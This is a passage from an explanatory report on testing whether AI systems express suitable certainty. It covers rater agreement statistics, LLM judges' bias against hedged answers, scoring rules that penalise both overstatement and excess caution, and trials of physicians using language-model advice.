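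Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes, because the two kinds shared few errors. But a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. These models were comparing responses, and their errors may overlap to a different degree when they check claims. The overlap may also extend beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model.

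Shared errors also weaken cross-model confidence scores. But a reliable document can expose an error that all the models share, because its contents don't depend on what the models have learned.

### Five procedures in an industrial setting

In an industrial test, the biggest apparent gain also came from supplying better information. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) compared five procedures at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. The procedures were meant to make answers consistent and traceable to the supplied data. In each of 100 runs per procedure, GPT-5-chat wrote one answer with the procedure and one with a plain prompt, then judged whether the procedure's answer was better, the same or worse.

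| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the answer until two successive versions are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts, then write from those facts alone | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Divide the analysis among four specialised calls | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a description of each component to the sensor data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a glossary of technical terms | 77 | 22 | 1 |

The descriptions covered what each component was, its normal range and what a fault in it would cause. With them, the model could trace warm air in a building to a valve stuck closed and explain how this overheated the compressor. In the worst procedure, the extracted facts often omitted requirements from the original request, such as monitoring and security, and so did the final plan. When the researchers gave the writing step the original request as a checklist, the judge preferred 8 of 10 answers.

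Freeman and colleagues state that they "do not claim that better judge verdicts necessarily mean ground-truth correctness." The model was judging its own work, and it may have preferred the answers with component descriptions partly because they were longer. A human reviewer who read 20 of those trials agreed that those answers were more useful, but found the judge somewhat too tolerant of wordiness. Each procedure also ran on a single fixed prompt, so the 100 runs show how much the answers vary on one task but not how the procedure would do on others.

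Two similar versions may both omit the same requirement, so Freeman and colleagues later replaced the repetition procedure with self-criticism, in which the model names exactly three flaws in its draft and fixes them. The judge preferred the result in all ten trials, but a model that must find three flaws may name stylistic ones. The judge assessed accuracy, clarity and directness, so the study does not show whether any of the procedures corrected overstated certainty.

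### Legal research tools

Legal research tools retrieve cases and statutes before they answer, so independent tests of them show how often products that work from documents still make errors. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), a Stanford study, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Some legal tool suppliers had advertised hallucination-free citations. The three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

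Newer results look better, though they come from different tools. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a test of Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. LegalTech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the tools were at least as accurate as human lawyers. According to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, the tools struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations. ChatGPT did well even though it is not a specialised legal tool.

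The Vals test can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved, because the market leaders did not take part (*Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

The published error and accuracy rates from both tests don't measure whether the tools sounded suitably certain. A legal answer can cite a real case correctly and still overstate what it shows. For example, it might call a clause "unenforceable" because one trial court refused to enforce it, even though other courts have disagreed. Accuracy rates also don't distinguish a tool that hedges its doubtful answers from one that states every answer with the same firmness.

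## How is a correction tested against expert judgement?

To find out whether a layer has made a model's wording suitably certain, a tester has to compare that wording with the opinions of experts who read the text, grades that an expert panel has already published, or what later turns out to be true.

### Three reference standards

Experts can rate the wording of any claim, including a recommendation or a finding too new for anyone to have graded. They also notice faults that a score would not reflect, such as a hedge attached to the wrong half of a sentence. But their ratings depend on their own beliefs and on the instructions they receive.

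A graded consensus, such as a guideline with GRADE ratings, fixes the answer before the test begins, but the tester has to know what the grades mean. In *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm*, "we recommend" marks a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a weak one. *Screening strategies for the early detection of non-cardia gastric cancer* (2026), a set of expert statements about stomach cancer, uses the same phrases to report a vote. "We recommend" means that at least 80% of the voting members strongly agreed, and "we suggest" means that the statement passed with less support. A panel can strongly agree on a statement that has weak evidence behind it. A layer that correctly chose its verb from the evidence would then fail a test that used these phrases as the standard.

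Only later outcomes can show that a whole field is overconfident. But testing against them takes time and many claims, and they can't settle whether a recommendation is right or show whether a claim had good support when someone made it. A team that tuned its layer on outcomes might therefore remove the "may" that a reader of medical reviews needs.

The ministry could reasonably check its evidence summaries against published grades, its forecasts against outcomes, and everything else against the judgement of expert raters. Some fields have little existing work to build on. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an undated Air University page, still treats how to verify that a model's intelligence summaries comply with Directive 203 as a research question.

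### How much do the raters agree?

If experts rate the wording, the first thing to check is whether they agree with each other. A simple percentage can mislead when most sentences get the same mark. For example, two reviewers might judge 100 of the ministry's sentences like this:

| | Reviewer B: fits | Reviewer B: too firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: fits** | 70 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A: too firm** | 10 | 10 |

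They agree on 80 sentences. But each of them passes 80% of the sentences, so if they had handed out their marks at random, they would both have passed 64% and both have failed 4%, and would have agreed on 68%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer had marked half of the sentences as failing and they had still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.60.

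In the guideline study, Maida and colleagues report a kappa of 0.912 for the three specialists who judged GPT-5.2's wording, using Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two raters. This value and the number of answers each specialist passed imply that all three agreed on 56 of the 59 answers.

The specialists worked from a shared coding guide with definitions and examples, so the high kappa mainly shows that they applied the guide consistently and can't show that the guide was right. If a guide required raters to fail any "should" in an answer about a weak recommendation, they would all fail "you should discuss the options with the patient", although that sentence commits the doctor to very little. Kappa would be perfect even though the verdict was wrong. One way to test a guide is to ask specialists who have never seen it how strong each recommendation in the same answers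 sounds, and compare their replies with the published strength.

A written rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had people use one to rate 240 model answers, mostly about naval decisions such as whether to engage an approaching ship. Agreement on how uncertain an answer sounded was only 0.039 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that allows for raters who see different items. This was the lowest alpha of the six qualities they rated. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was much higher, at 0.602, but it covers only pairs who had at least five answers in common, so it may rest on very little data. Reporting only the kappa would have made the uncertainty scale look much more dependable than it was.

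Experts also tend to agree more about what an answer recommends than about the reasons it gives. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* describes a small 2025 study by Horesh and colleagues, in which three colorectal surgeons assessed ChatGPT's advice on 15 people with rectal cancer. The surgeons' agreement was moderate on how closely the advice matched the hospital team's decisions, but only slight on how well ChatGPT had justified it.

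### How evenly do experts apply their own scale?

Using published grades avoids recruiting raters, but people assigned those grades too. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts working on the IPCC's sixth assessment and its special reports. In all, 346 experts opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Respondents saw a likelihood term paired with a confidence level and gave the range of probabilities they thought the combination stood for. An answer counted as correct if it lay inside the range in the IPCC's guidance, which for "likely" is 66% to 100%.

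| Combination | Answers inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The scoring was strict, since an expert who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% would have failed. The guidance also mostly discourages using the two medium-confidence combinations for events. But even in the best case, half of the answers fell outside the range. Of the experts who identified with a single discipline, 29% gave all eight of their answers outside it.

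Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 50% of engineers, though only 16 physical scientists and 26 engineers answered. When the evidence was robust but scientists disagreed about it, 14% of experts declined to give a confidence level, compared with 3% when evidence and agreement were both strong. One respondent doubted that the confidence scale suited the social sciences and asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

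IPCC authors agree on their published labels in teams, which probably evens out some of this variation. But when a model misses a ClimateX label by one level, another team of authors might have missed it too. A tester could check this by having a second team relabel a sample of the findings. The share of published labels that team matches would be a realistic target for a model, and more informative than 100%.

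### Counting gains and losses

Once there is a standard, researchers have to test whether the layer brought the wording closer to it. In the guideline study, the number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56 out of 59 when the prompt told GPT-5.2 to consider the published ratings. Both prompts covered the same cases, so the researchers could compare the answers case by case with McNemar's exact test.

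The test uses only the cases whose verdict changed. It calculates how likely a balance of gains and losses at least this uneven would be if each change were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A net rise of 12 could come from 12 gains and no losses. The chance of 12 tosses all landing heads is 1 in 4,096. Twelve losses would have been just as unlikely, so the test doubles this to 1 in 2,048, a p-value of about 0.0005.

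Maida and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which is possible only if 12 answers went from unsuitable to suitable wording and none went the other way. Thirteen gains and one loss would produce the same net rise, but the p-value would be about 0.002, and more losses would raise it further.

A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't show how good the new wording is. The 95% interval around 56 of 59 is roughly 86% to 99%, so as many as one answer in seven could still have unsuitable wording on similar cases. The uncertainty is greater for weak recommendations, which caused most of the problems with the plain prompt, because there were only 15 of them. Even if all 15 passed with the longer prompt, the true rate could be as low as 78%. These intervals assume that the raters were right and don't cover the variation between runs.

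### More accurate, or only more cautious?

A layer can reduce one kind of error just by becoming more cautious, and a test that counts only that kind of error will miss this. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a hospital study of patients who have had a brain haemorrhage from a burst aneurysm. Some of these patients lose blood supply to part of the brain in the following two weeks, a complication that doctors find hard to predict.

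The researchers gave the records of 216 past patients to GPT-5.5 Thinking and to two intensive-care specialists. All three estimated each patient's risk from the data available on day 1, then again with the data from day 3 and day 5. A separate panel of three specialists judged that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not, but could not classify the other 15. The table shows ranges over the three time points, except in the last row, which pools them.

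| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70–0.75 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Patients with the complication rated "low risk" | 3–12% | 12–23% |
| Patients without the complication rated "low risk" | 30.5% | about 53% |

The second row measures false reassurance, the most dangerous error here, and the model looks clearly safer on that row alone. With the data up to day 5, it wrongly reassured only two of the 60 patients. But its AUROC was no better than the specialists', so it was no better at telling patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't. It called fewer people low risk in both groups. Of the 141 patients who never developed the complication, it rated about 43 as low risk at a typical time point, while a specialist rated about 75 as low risk. A hospital that followed the model would have had about 32 more patients to watch closely or scan without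 need, which doctors call over-triage. The extra caution may be justified for a complication this serious, but it isn't better judgement. A layer that softened every claim by one step would also reduce false reassurance and increase needless caution, without getting better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

The model was almost as confident in its estimates when it was wrong as when it was right, averaging about 73% and 74% respectively, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. A tester who checked only whether its answers were stable would have missed this, because its risk estimates hardly changed when the researchers repeated the questions.

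Ay and colleagues also found that the result depended on how the comparison was made. The model gave exact percentages, while the specialists chose from four bands. When the researchers put the model's percentages into the same bands, its AUROC on day 1 fell from 0.703 to 0.666, and the model no longer met the study's criterion for being no worse than a specialist. By day 5, 16 of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication, so some of the predictions used data from after it had begun. Excluding those patients lowered the day-5 AUROC from 0.747 to 0.710. A standard score for brain swelling on the first scan reached 0.716 on its own.

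Even the outcome in this study depended partly on expert judgement. The panel settled disagreements by majority vote and did not record individual votes, so nobody can calculate how much its members agreed.

### Criteria written by physicians

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians set the standard separately for each conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. Each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points.

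One part of the benchmark covers answers under uncertainty, using conversations for which physicians agreed on which of three situations applied. The uncertainty may be reducible, because the user has left out something important or phrased the question ambiguously. It may be irreducible, because medicine has no settled answer. Or there may be no real uncertainty. The first situation seems to call for a request for the missing information, the second for a hedge, and the third for a plain answer. A test with all three can therefore detect blanket hedging, which suits only the second.

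*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Of the benchmark's seven themes, hedging had the least disagreement, at 19.2%, and seeking more context had the most, at 30.0%. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was 77.5%, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.36.

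The disagreement had a surprising pattern:

| Situation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question lacked information, but no more often when the medicine was unsettled. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the researchers could not trace most of the variation to anything they measured. It is still a reason for the ministry to give its raters the full systematic review, so that they don't have to guess what the evidence was.

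GPT-4.1, a language model, does the routine grading for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement among physicians. These figures use a different measure from the 77.5%. They argue that disagreement among physicians limits how high any grader can score. Nearly all the cases had only two physicians, so when they disagreed there was no majority view to treat as correct. They suggest keeping every rater's grade, because otherwise a model that sides with a minority of physicians looks the same as one that is wrong.

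Experts also disagree with themselves. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, doctors who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis both times in only 53% of cases. HealthBench never showed a physician the same case twice, so it isn't known how much of the disagreement between its physicians would change on a second reading.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, when the benchmark was released, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' answers. In April 2026, OpenAI followed that benchmark with HealthBench Professional, which tests clinical tasks such as documentation and research. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians also scored higher than physicians. These overall scores also reward completeness and clear communication, so a model can outscore physicians and still state its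 weakest claims too confidently.

### Language models as judges of hedged text

Many researchers save money by having a language model judge the results of a layer. This is risky when the layer adds hedges, because some judges mark down hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers to factual questions. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and an answer to mark, with or without an added phrase, such as "I'm not sure, but", that left the answer's content unchanged. The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

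| Judge | Without hedge | With hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6%, up from 82.1%), but only because it rejected more hedged answers in general, including correct ones. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers, right or wrong. Hedges hardly affected people, whose accuracy was 87.3% without them and 87.0% with them, though each version had only 100 answers and three raters.

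Hedging can reverse a judge's ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons with the weaker one. With hedges added to its answers, the stronger model won only 22.8%. A team that used this judge to compare a model with and without a hedging layer could easily conclude that the layer had made the answers worse.

These judges are old, and some of the hedges were clumsy, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer" before a definite answer. But *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar bias with hedged and confident versions of job interview answers that had the same technical content. Llama 70B judged that 7 of 11 confident answers showed at least a basic understanding of the subject, and that none of the hedged answers showed a clear understanding.

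The judge's instructions also affect how much a confident tone sways the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers sound more confident and measured how far the verdicts shifted. With an ordinary prompt, the shift was 4 to 11 percentage points. One alternative prompt reduced it to 2 points or less, while another raised it to 8 to 14 points. The paper attributes the increase to scoring criteria such as fluency and authority, which an assertive tone can satisfy even when the content is no better.

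A judge that rates only how certain a sentence sounds avoids some of this bias, because it doesn't have to decide whether the answer is good. *MetaFaith* used a judge of this kind, but the judge's prompt contains rules that readers may not agree with. It ranks "likely" as more assertive than "probable", whereas GRADE's template treats "likely" and "probably" as equivalent. It also gives the highest decisiveness score to any answer that avoids the question.

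Before relying on a judge, the ministry could take 100 sentences that its experts have already rated, add or remove a hedge in each, and have both the experts and the judge rate the new versions. If the judge's ratings change when the experts' don't, or change in the opposite direction, they are weak evidence of whether the layer works.

### A test design

To test a layer that matches wording to GRADE ratings, the ministry could collect 200 claims from systematic reviews and have the system write each one in three versions: the plain model's wording, the layer's wording, and a blanket-hedging version that puts "may" in every sentence. Blanket hedging takes almost no effort, so if the layer does no better, its confidence estimates and checkers are adding nothing useful.

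The raters should not know which version they are reading or what grade the evidence received. Maida and colleagues' raters knew the grades. The ministry can avoid this by asking raters only how certain each sentence sounds, on GRADE's four levels, and having a program compare their answers with the published grade. Each rater should see only one version of a claim and should rate a few sentences twice, some weeks apart, to show how consistent the ratings are.

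The scoring has to penalise excess caution. Imagine that, of every 100 claims, 60 have strong enough evidence for a flat statement and 40 need a hedge, and that the results are:

| Version | Too firm | Too cautious | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Blanket hedging | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Layer | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If the ministry counted only overstatement, hedging every answer would get a perfect score. In the guideline study, all 59 answers would have passed under that rule, but no more than about 25 would have passed if the raters had also failed needless hedges, because the other 34 statements were strong recommendations with good evidence.

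The two kinds of error can be weighted differently. If an overstatement counts five times as much as an unnecessary hedge, the layer in the table still has the lowest penalty, 49 points against 60 for blanket hedging. If it counts seven times as much, blanket hedging has the lower penalty, 60 points against 65. The ministry should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results, based on how much each error would harm its readers.

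Where the system states percentages, the scoring rule itself can encourage overstatement, as in Friedman and Zeckhauser's example of the analyst. *Certainty robustness* (2026) has the same problem. It adds the stated confidence to a model's score if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong, so stating 100% pays best whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) avoids this with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

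score = 2 × p × y − p²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 100% scores 0.20, and stating 30% scores 0.27. An honest estimate always has the highest expected score, and overstatement and excess caution both lower it.

The test claims should not have been used to write the prompts, fit the formulas or choose the thresholds. Setting aside whole reviews is safest, because sentences from one review often share the same evidence and wording. The reviews should also date from after the model's training data ends, and the system should not be able to look up the published rating unless it will have that access in normal use. If 190 of 200 claims were worded suitably, the 95% interval would be roughly 91% to 98%, narrower than the guideline study's. The true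 uncertainty is larger if many of the claims come from the same few reviews.

The ministry should keep the test claims private and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. McNemar's test can compare the old and new versions claim by claim. Each round also needs some new claims, because a team that keeps adjusting its layer after looking at the same 200 will gradually fit it to them. If a language model does any of the judging, it should also re-mark the saved answers from the previous round. Any change in those marks would come from the judge, because the answers are the same.

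## Do better hedges lead professionals to better decisions?

A layer can pass every test of its wording without affecting decisions, because readers choose how to respond to a hedge. An official who reads that waiving fees "may increase" cataract surgery might look up the systematic review, discount the claim or ignore the "may". Most experiments on these reactions have used members of the public. A few recent trials used physicians, but they varied the model's advice or added a warning next to it, and did not vary the hedges in the text.

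### Random hedges can still help

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

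One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", on half of the system's answers. Another saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

The table shows how often participants' final answers were right. Participants who saw the system's answers without hedges were right 63.9% of the time. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People without the system did best, at 74.2%, which is not surprising because the system was wrong half the time.

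| What participants saw | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| System that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Random hedges don't show which answers are wrong, so they seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Still, readers of a hedged wrong answer did worse than people who had never seen the system.

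The table also shows roughly when a hedge is worth adding. First-person hedges lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. By these figures, they help if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right (8.4 ÷ 11.4). Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2 in the same two cases, so their limit is about 57%. If a model is right 90% of the time and a layer hedges its answers at random, readers' accuracy on the hedged answers would fall by about 2 points with first-person hedges and 9 with impersonal ones. A layer that puts its hedges mostly on wrong answers could still help, so discrimination matters to readers as well as testers.

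These limits are approximate because the breakdown was exploratory, the two groups that saw hedges each had fewer than 100 people, and readers might react differently to a system that is usually right. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit. On unhedged wrong answers, the first-person group did better than people whose system never hedged (43.6% against 33.0%), perhaps because the hedges had made them warier of the system in general.

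The effect of a hedge also depends on what surrounds it. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that lay participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those beginning "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". Participants in the medical study agreed with about 73% of answers with a first-person hedge. Agreement is a looser measure than reliance, since people may reach the same answer independently. But the hedged answers also came with a paragraph of explanation and links, which may have reassured readers.

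### Readers need something else to go on

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. They showed 301 lay participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants' estimates after reading the ordinary explanations did so less well, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated how often the models were right.

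In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's probability. The researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the wording matched that probability, to simulate a system that hedges when it should. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

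Participants could sense that an answer was doubtful, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Much of the difference between the two studies is probably because the medical participants could search the web, while participants in the other study had to rely on what they already knew. Professionals usually have knowledge, colleagues and documents to turn to, so a well-placed hedge might help them more than it helped these lay readers, though neither study tested that. The ministry therefore has a reason to put a link to the systematic review next to the "may".

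It also helps to say what the doubt is based on. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studied medical answers that displayed uncertainty in different ways. Several participants complained that they didn't understand how the system had worked out its certainty, which made it hard to act on. Many checked the answers even when no uncertainty was shown, often because a language model had misled them before. For such readers, a hedge may be most useful for showing where to check first.

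### What readers infer when nothing is stated

Readers can assume a confidence level even when none is stated. A Ukrainian news report from May 2026, Ракурс's *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту* ("People overestimate the reliability of artificial intelligence's answers"), describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo and University College London. Participants watched people or AI systems make decisions, then judged how confident each had been. They attributed more confidence to AI systems than to people, even when the answers were the same. They also assumed more confidence when an answer came quickly, when the decision seemed easy, and when they believed the system was capable, whether or not that belief was justified.

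If this carries over to written analysis, some layers will affect how confident an answer seems in ways their designers didn't intend. A layer that samples twenty answers before replying will be slower, and readers may take the delay as a sign of doubt even when all twenty answers agree. A fast reply from a well-known model may seem confident even if it contains hedges.

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and least confident when it came with only a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A layer that adds a paragraph of caveats could therefore make a weak claim more convincing.

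Expert readers' trust may also depend on how polished the text is. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise three versions of research abstracts: one written by the paper's human authors, one edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. The readers could not reliably tell which was which, but they rated the edited versions most trustworthy and the fully machine-written ones least. A rewriting layer also edits text, so the hedges it adds might lower trust while its polishing raises it.

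### What happened in trials with physicians

In the trials with physicians, performance depended heavily on whether the model's advice was right. In a trial in Pakistan that Managed Healthcare Executive covered in July 2026, 58 physicians worked through six written cases using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4o. Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on a scoring guide for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. Less experienced physicians gained the most.

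The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, according to its preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the researchers' university in Lahore, reports that all the physicians first completed 20 hours of training in AI tools, including how to recognise a model's mistakes. A KAUST talk abstract, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), attributes a 27.5-point gain to this training. But both groups had the training, so the trial measured the benefit of having the model.

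In a secondary analysis, the model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it, but in about a third of cases, the physicians with the model did better than the model alone. A physician's judgement is most valuable in those cases, and a good hedge, like good deferral, would direct attention to them. The trial didn't vary the model's wording, so it can't show whether hedges would have had that effect.

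Access to a model doesn't always help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians seem to have made little use of it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. The physicians in Pakistan had a newer model, the training and a much lower starting score, any of which could explain their larger gain.

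*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a second trial in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025, that tested what happens when the model is wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with the same amount of training could choose to consult GPT-4o on six cases, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

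The flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, according to KAUST. The talk abstract describes this as a fall relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had error-free advice from the model, so the figure doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Their 20 hours of training, including practice in spotting errors, was not enough to protect them from the flawed advice.

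Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, came closest to testing an added layer on professionals. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was deliberately wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw a reminder of the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating the advice. As with cross-model confidence scores, the rating came from other language models, in this case the average of three. Together, the two additions raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 points compared with physicians who saw only the advice.

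This is encouraging, but the ministry shouldn't expect the same gain. The trial tested both cues together, so the reminder may explain part of the gain. A warning can also help far more when advice is wrong half the time than when it is usually right. Because the researchers planted the errors, other models may have detected them more easily than the errors that models tend to share. Finally, the warning was a coloured light next to the text, which may have been harder to overlook than a "may" mid-sentence. Nobody has shown that rewording the sentence would work as well.

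### What hedges cost the reader

The main argument for hedging is that confident mistakes can do harm. Maximin Lange, who tests models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive that disagreeing with a fluent system takes considerable mental effort, especially on a busy shift. He thinks the system should show its uncertainty so that clinicians don't have to second-guess it constantly. The trial with planted errors supports his concern, since even trained physicians followed bad advice they could have ignored.

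Hedges can also put people off a useful tool. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. One called the system "very non-committal". This reluctance was sensible because the system was wrong half the time. The same reluctance would have been harmful in the trial by Goh and colleagues, where physicians already gained little from a model that scored well above them.

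A hedge can also hide or damage a sound finding. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which quantity two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible for carts that are stuck together, and then said that they would have the same velocity. The instruction had led the model to invent a reason for doubt, and a reader would have had to work out which half of the explanation to believe. A layer is safer if it changes only the words that express certainty and leaves the reasoning alone.

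Readers may also take a hedge as an attempt to avoid blame. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. More than half of those who had seen hedges said it couldn't answer the question properly, for instance because its sources conflicted. But a few thought it was protecting its credibility, following rules about medical advice or trying "to absolve it of responsibility" for mistakes. A reader who sees a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the claim. If the ministry's brief hedges every claim, the reader also has to find the weak ones, which the layer was supposed to identify.

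A model can sometimes replace a vague hedge with a question. "Does the patient take blood thinners?" gives a doctor something specific to check, unlike "this may not apply to every patient." Lange and colleagues developed BODHI, a framework that encourages medical models to express doubt and ask for missing information. It raised the rate of suitable clarifying questions from under 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another. So far the researchers have tested BODHI only on written cases, and more questions don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

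### Advice for decision-makers in intelligence

Intelligence agencies have long tried to keep doubt visible as a judgement moves up to ministers. In the UK, the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) recall this finding in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a report that the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute. They warn that analysts who see AI systems as infallible may stop challenging them, and that an early AI-generated finding can anchor decision-makers even after human analysts have lowered the estimated threat.

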